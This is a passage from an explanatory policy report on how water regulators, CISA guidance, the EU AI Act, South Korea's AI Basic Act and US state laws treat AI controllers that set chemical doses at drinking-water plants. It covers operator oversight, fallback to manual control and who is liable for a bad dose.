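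The board asks for a full evaluation of each plant, and a state engineer who understands learned controllers could use that to demand version control and skill tests, but would have to think of doing so. The board's general conditions for new technology could even be easy for a utility to meet. States may accept a new process after thorough testing at comparable full-scale plants, after a long enough pilot, or if a performance bond or similar arrangement protects the owners. A bond would help pay for a replacement controller but wouldn't prevent illness.

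### What CISA and its partners advise

In December 2025, CISA and its foreign partners published guidance that directly addresses several of these gaps, but it is voluntary and doesn't override existing law.

The agencies warn about drift, and about staff relying so heavily on AI that they lose the manual skills they need in an outage. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or what they can see and hear. This advice conflicts with telling operators to ignore an odd noise until a sensor confirms it.

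CISA advises utilities to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises them to set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant goes back to non-AI systems. The guidance gives no numbers for these thresholds, so a utility would have to work them out, for example from a cumulative-sum chart of settled-water turbidity and the time its staff need to respond.

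A strict reading of the advice on active control counts against plants such as Drayton Valley, where the AI changes coagulant setpoints by itself. On a milder reading, "limit" allows AI control within operating limits, with a person stepping in at defined points. The milder reading fits water treatment better, because operators who are constantly asked for approval soon give it without checking. But it is defensible only where something independent of the AI can catch a bad dose that the operator misses.

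CISA is firmer about large language models, saying they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible but false information. K-water's plan to have language models explain doses calculated by other software seems compatible with this. But if a reassuring explanation leads an operator to leave a wrong dose in place, the language model has contributed to a safety decision, so staff need to test the explanations too.

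Some of the advice affects what a utility can buy. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the plant's control network without giving outside systems lasting access to it, but a cloud-based AI that writes setpoints needs inbound access. Software that runs on a server at the plant, as RL Core's does at Drayton Valley, avoids much of this problem, though the vendor may still want remote access for updates.

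The guidance covers AI used for control in less detail than AI used for analysis. Both of its worked examples are about predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and in one of them the AI can only read plant data. The agencies acknowledge that existing international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants. For a utility whose AI sets chemical doses, the document provides good warnings but few tests that the utility could copy into a contract.

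### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding, and it places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers AI meant as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list doesn't name wastewater, so an AI like the one that controls EPCOR's scrubbers in Edmonton would probably fall outside it.

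These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them. Cooley (2026), another law firm, reports that the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for the category that includes water supply now start on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. European Parliament Research expects the whole Act to apply in 2028 (*AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

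Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and bring it to a safe stop. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

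These duties cover much of what an operator needs to take over from the AI, including the ability to notice and understand a problem and the authority to act on it. The reference to a safe state also partly covers the fallback. The duties are weakest on timing, because neither article requires the utility to calculate whether a corrected dose would reach the filters before customers were harmed. The Act also does not specify how often overseers should practise.

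Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be reassessed for compliance after a substantial change. Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the supplier defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A controller that may learn a correction of up to 3 mg/L around a tested dose could fit this exception well, but an open-ended promise that the software "adapts to the seasons" probably wouldn't. For water supply, the supplier normally does the assessment itself, without an outside body, so its reliability depends on the quality of the supplier's own testing.

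Users must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. A utility would be wise to keep them longer, because investigators looking into a dosing error in April will want to see how the AI behaved during the previous spring's runoff.

### Is a dosing optimiser a safety component?

All of these duties depend on whether the controller is a safety component, and it is uncertain whether an AI that optimises doses is one. The amended definition, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

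According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, a system fulfils a safety function if its supplier intends it to "prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property". Systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation do not fulfil one.

Three versions of the same software show how much turns on the details.

- **The software only trims the coagulant dose to save money.** Separate instruments check the water, and separate interlocks divert it if it is cloudy. The software has no safety function. Its failure shouldn't endanger anyone as long as the protection works, so it probably isn't a safety component.
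- **The software trims the dose and also decides when to divert cloudy water.** Diversion protects people, so the software isn't solely an optimiser, and it probably is a safety component.
- **The software trims the dose at a plant with no independent protection.** It still has no stated safety function, but a wrong dose could let *Cryptosporidium* through the filters. On the second part of the definition, it looks like a safety component.

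The third case is hard because the critical-infrastructure category covers only AI that is *intended* as a safety component. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of draft official guidance, calls this "a narrow gateway". A supplier could argue that it never intended its cost-saving software to protect anyone, even if its failure could harm people. A regulator could answer that the definition of a safety component includes those whose failure is dangerous in order to cover such software. The regulator's argument seems better for public health, but the supplier's may fit the wording of the category more closely.

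Software that sets chlorine doses is even harder to classify, because two readings are plausible. The purpose of a chlorine dose is to kill pathogens, so the software seems by definition to prevent a risk to health. But recital 55 of the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it or the public but aren't necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. A waterworks can't function properly without disinfection, which suggests that the chlorine controller is part of the process and not a safety component.

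Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft guidance, human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends only on the system's intended purpose. Software that only advises operators when to divert water could therefore be classed as high-risk. That makes sense, given how readily people accept a machine's advice.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. The regulation that changed the definition came later, on 8 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the final guidelines may differ from the draft. The Commission also says that its practical examples aren't exhaustive and may change. Until the final guidelines appear, a supplier who wants certainty should ask the national authority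 in writing.

The case for the narrower definition is reasonable. According to the amending regulation, the old wording could classify systems as high-risk when the danger didn't justify it. A small waterworks shouldn't need a file of legal documents for software whose worst possible failure is wasting alum. The exemption also gives suppliers and utilities a reason to build the independent protection that makes a plant safe.

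But a controller with no safety function can still make a plant less safe by making the interlocks act more often. The narrow definition also exempts software that takes over routine tuning from operators. If a dosing optimiser isn't high-risk, the Act's detailed duties on competent overseers don't apply to it, and the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether staff can still choose a dose. European utilities with such software will have to get those protections from drinking-water regulators or their own policies.

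### South Korea and the US states

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is simpler to apply because it lists the production of drinking water among the fields in which AI can count as "high-impact". The AI must also be capable of seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. A coagulant controller plausibly meets both conditions, and under the Act, it doesn't matter whether the supplier calls it a safety component. A company can still argue that tight limits and independent protection keep the controller's effect small.

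Companies must check in advance whether their AI is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it is, they must manage its risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. They must also be able to explain its results as far as technology allows, which is relevant to K-water's difficulty with operators who can't follow the AI's reasoning. These duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer services with it. K-water seems to qualify, since it developed its own system and has transferred technology to other firms.

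Enforcement is light. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $21,600), less than half of what an average K-water plant was expected to save on chemicals in a year. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Embarrassment probably deters a state-owned company more than these fines do.

In the United States, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys AI that controls critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It can be written after deployment, which is late for a waterworks because customers may already be drinking water that the AI has treated.

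California's Senate Bill 833, introduced in 2025, proposed a much stricter rule for state agencies that run critical infrastructure. A person would have to monitor a covered AI in real time and approve its actions before they took effect. The bill didn't cover the cities, districts and companies that supply most Californians with water. Requiring approval for every action would also bring back the problem of operators accepting requests without reading them.

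Ordinary drinking-water law still applies everywhere. The US limits on turbidity and chlorine by-products are the same whether an operator or an AI chooses the dose. These limits are a useful backstop, but a utility usually discovers it has exceeded them only after treatment has gone wrong.

### K-water's proposed ISO standard

An international standard for AI-run water plants could fill some of the gaps. In October 2025 Shin reported that K-water was leading work on one at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), with a target of 2027. It would cover the design of such plants and methods for evaluating them. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a small utility could cite this one instead of writing its own tests.

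K-water also stands to gain commercially from the standard. Shin's presentation describes a plan to obtain ten patents tied to it by 2028 and to lead the global supply of AI water plants. If the standard described K-water's design, competitors might have to license it. That gives other countries' regulators and operators a reason to take part in the drafting. The work is still worth taking seriously, because no other organisation has comparable experience with AI in dozens of drinking-water plants.

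The standard's choice of measures will matter more than who proposes it. A good evaluation would require the supplier to block a sample pipe, freeze a sensor's reading and restart a drained settling tank, and then record how long the plant took to reach a safe state. It should also test whether the plant's own staff can run the plant without the AI. An evaluation based on chemical savings and average turbidity would have the same weakness as the published results.

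### The regimes compared

| | Ten States policy (2012) | Wisconsin NR 810.21 | CISA guidance | EU AI Act, if high-risk | South Korea, if high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Only where a state adopts it | Yes | No | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Approval before use | State approves unattended running | State approves unattended running of surface-water plants | None, but advises testing away from the live plant first | Supplier normally assesses itself | Company checks its own status, and the ministry can confirm it |
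| Manual capability | All equipment and processes | Override of all functions | Failsafe return to older automation or manual control | People can override and stop the AI | Human supervision |
| Operator competence | Certified operator on standby, training plan | Standby operators, manual of alarm responses | Training to keep manual skills and check the AI | Competent, trained overseers with authority | No specific skill test |
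| Monitoring | Alarms, daily visits, weekly system checks | Alarms, daily visits, continuous turbidity and chlorine readings where appropriate | Logs, drift detection, thresholds for leaving AI control | Logs and the supplier's monitoring after sale | Risk management and records |
| Incident reporting | Problems and alarms from the demonstration | List of alarms from the demonstration | Voluntary sharing | Supplier reports serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Not among the main duties |

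The older water rules are the most specific about equipment and the presence of staff, while the AI laws deal better with documentation and human oversight. None of the five sets a minimum amount of practice without the AI, although nuclear regulators set a minimum time on shift. A utility could combine the strongest parts of the five: a demonstration under the Ten States policy, CISA's thresholds for leaving AI control, and the EU's rule that learning must stay within documented bounds. It could also set its own practice schedule.

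### Who answers for a bad dose

When a wrong dose makes people ill, the utility is normally the first to be held responsible, because drinking-water rules make the supplier responsible for meeting the limits, whatever software it uses. A contract can make the vendor pay some of the cost afterwards, but it can't transfer that duty. CISA similarly says that humans remain responsible for safety. It advises organisations to define everyone's role before an incident, partly to avoid confusion about liability.

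Individual operators can also face criminal charges. In 2000, contaminated well water in Walkerton, Ontario, killed seven people and made about 2,300 ill. Two brothers who ran the town's water system later pleaded guilty to common nuisance, and one went to jail. They had neglected chlorination and falsified records, which is very different from trusting a faulty AI. Still, a certified operator is the obvious person to blame, because the certificate is meant to show who is competent to be in charge. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2025) supports mandatory certification for people in responsible charge of treatment plants.

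It is unfair to blame an operator for failing to stop an AI that nobody could have stopped in time. Such blame can easily occur because the log will show who was on duty but not how confusing the screen was. At Richmond, the state pointed to the operators in an early notice, before engineers had compared the time the operators needed with the time they had. An investigator should ask whether the operator had accurate information, enough time, the authority to act and a working fallback. If any of these was missing, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed or approved the arrangement.

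The vendor should at least answer for whether its software can recognise a frozen or implausible sensor reading, and for any update that changes how the software handles one. Vendors reasonably point out that they don't clean the sensors or maintain the pumps. If silt clogs the turbidity meter and the AI underdoses, a vendor may say the software worked as designed. That defence is weak when the fault is foreseeable, as it is here, because clogged meters are routine at waterworks.

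The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court deciding whether software was defective can consider its ability to keep learning after the sale, and the supplier is liable for defects caused by updates it controls. People made ill by their water could therefore have a claim against the software supplier as well as the utility.

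Elsewhere, much depends on the contract. For packaged treatment plants, the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board says contracts must include appropriate safeguards for the water supplier. It lets states give new technology interim or conditional approval if the contract protects the supplier when the treatment falls short of the vendor's claims. A utility can ask for the same protection when it buys a learned controller. But software vendors often cap their liability at about a year's fees, which would cover very little of the cost of an outbreak like North Battleford's.

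A small town may not have the bargaining power to remove such a cap, but it can still insist on terms the vendor can easily meet, such as notice before every update, the right to refuse one, and full access to the logs and saved models after an incident. Without those records, the town might be unable to show that a bad dose was the vendor's fault.
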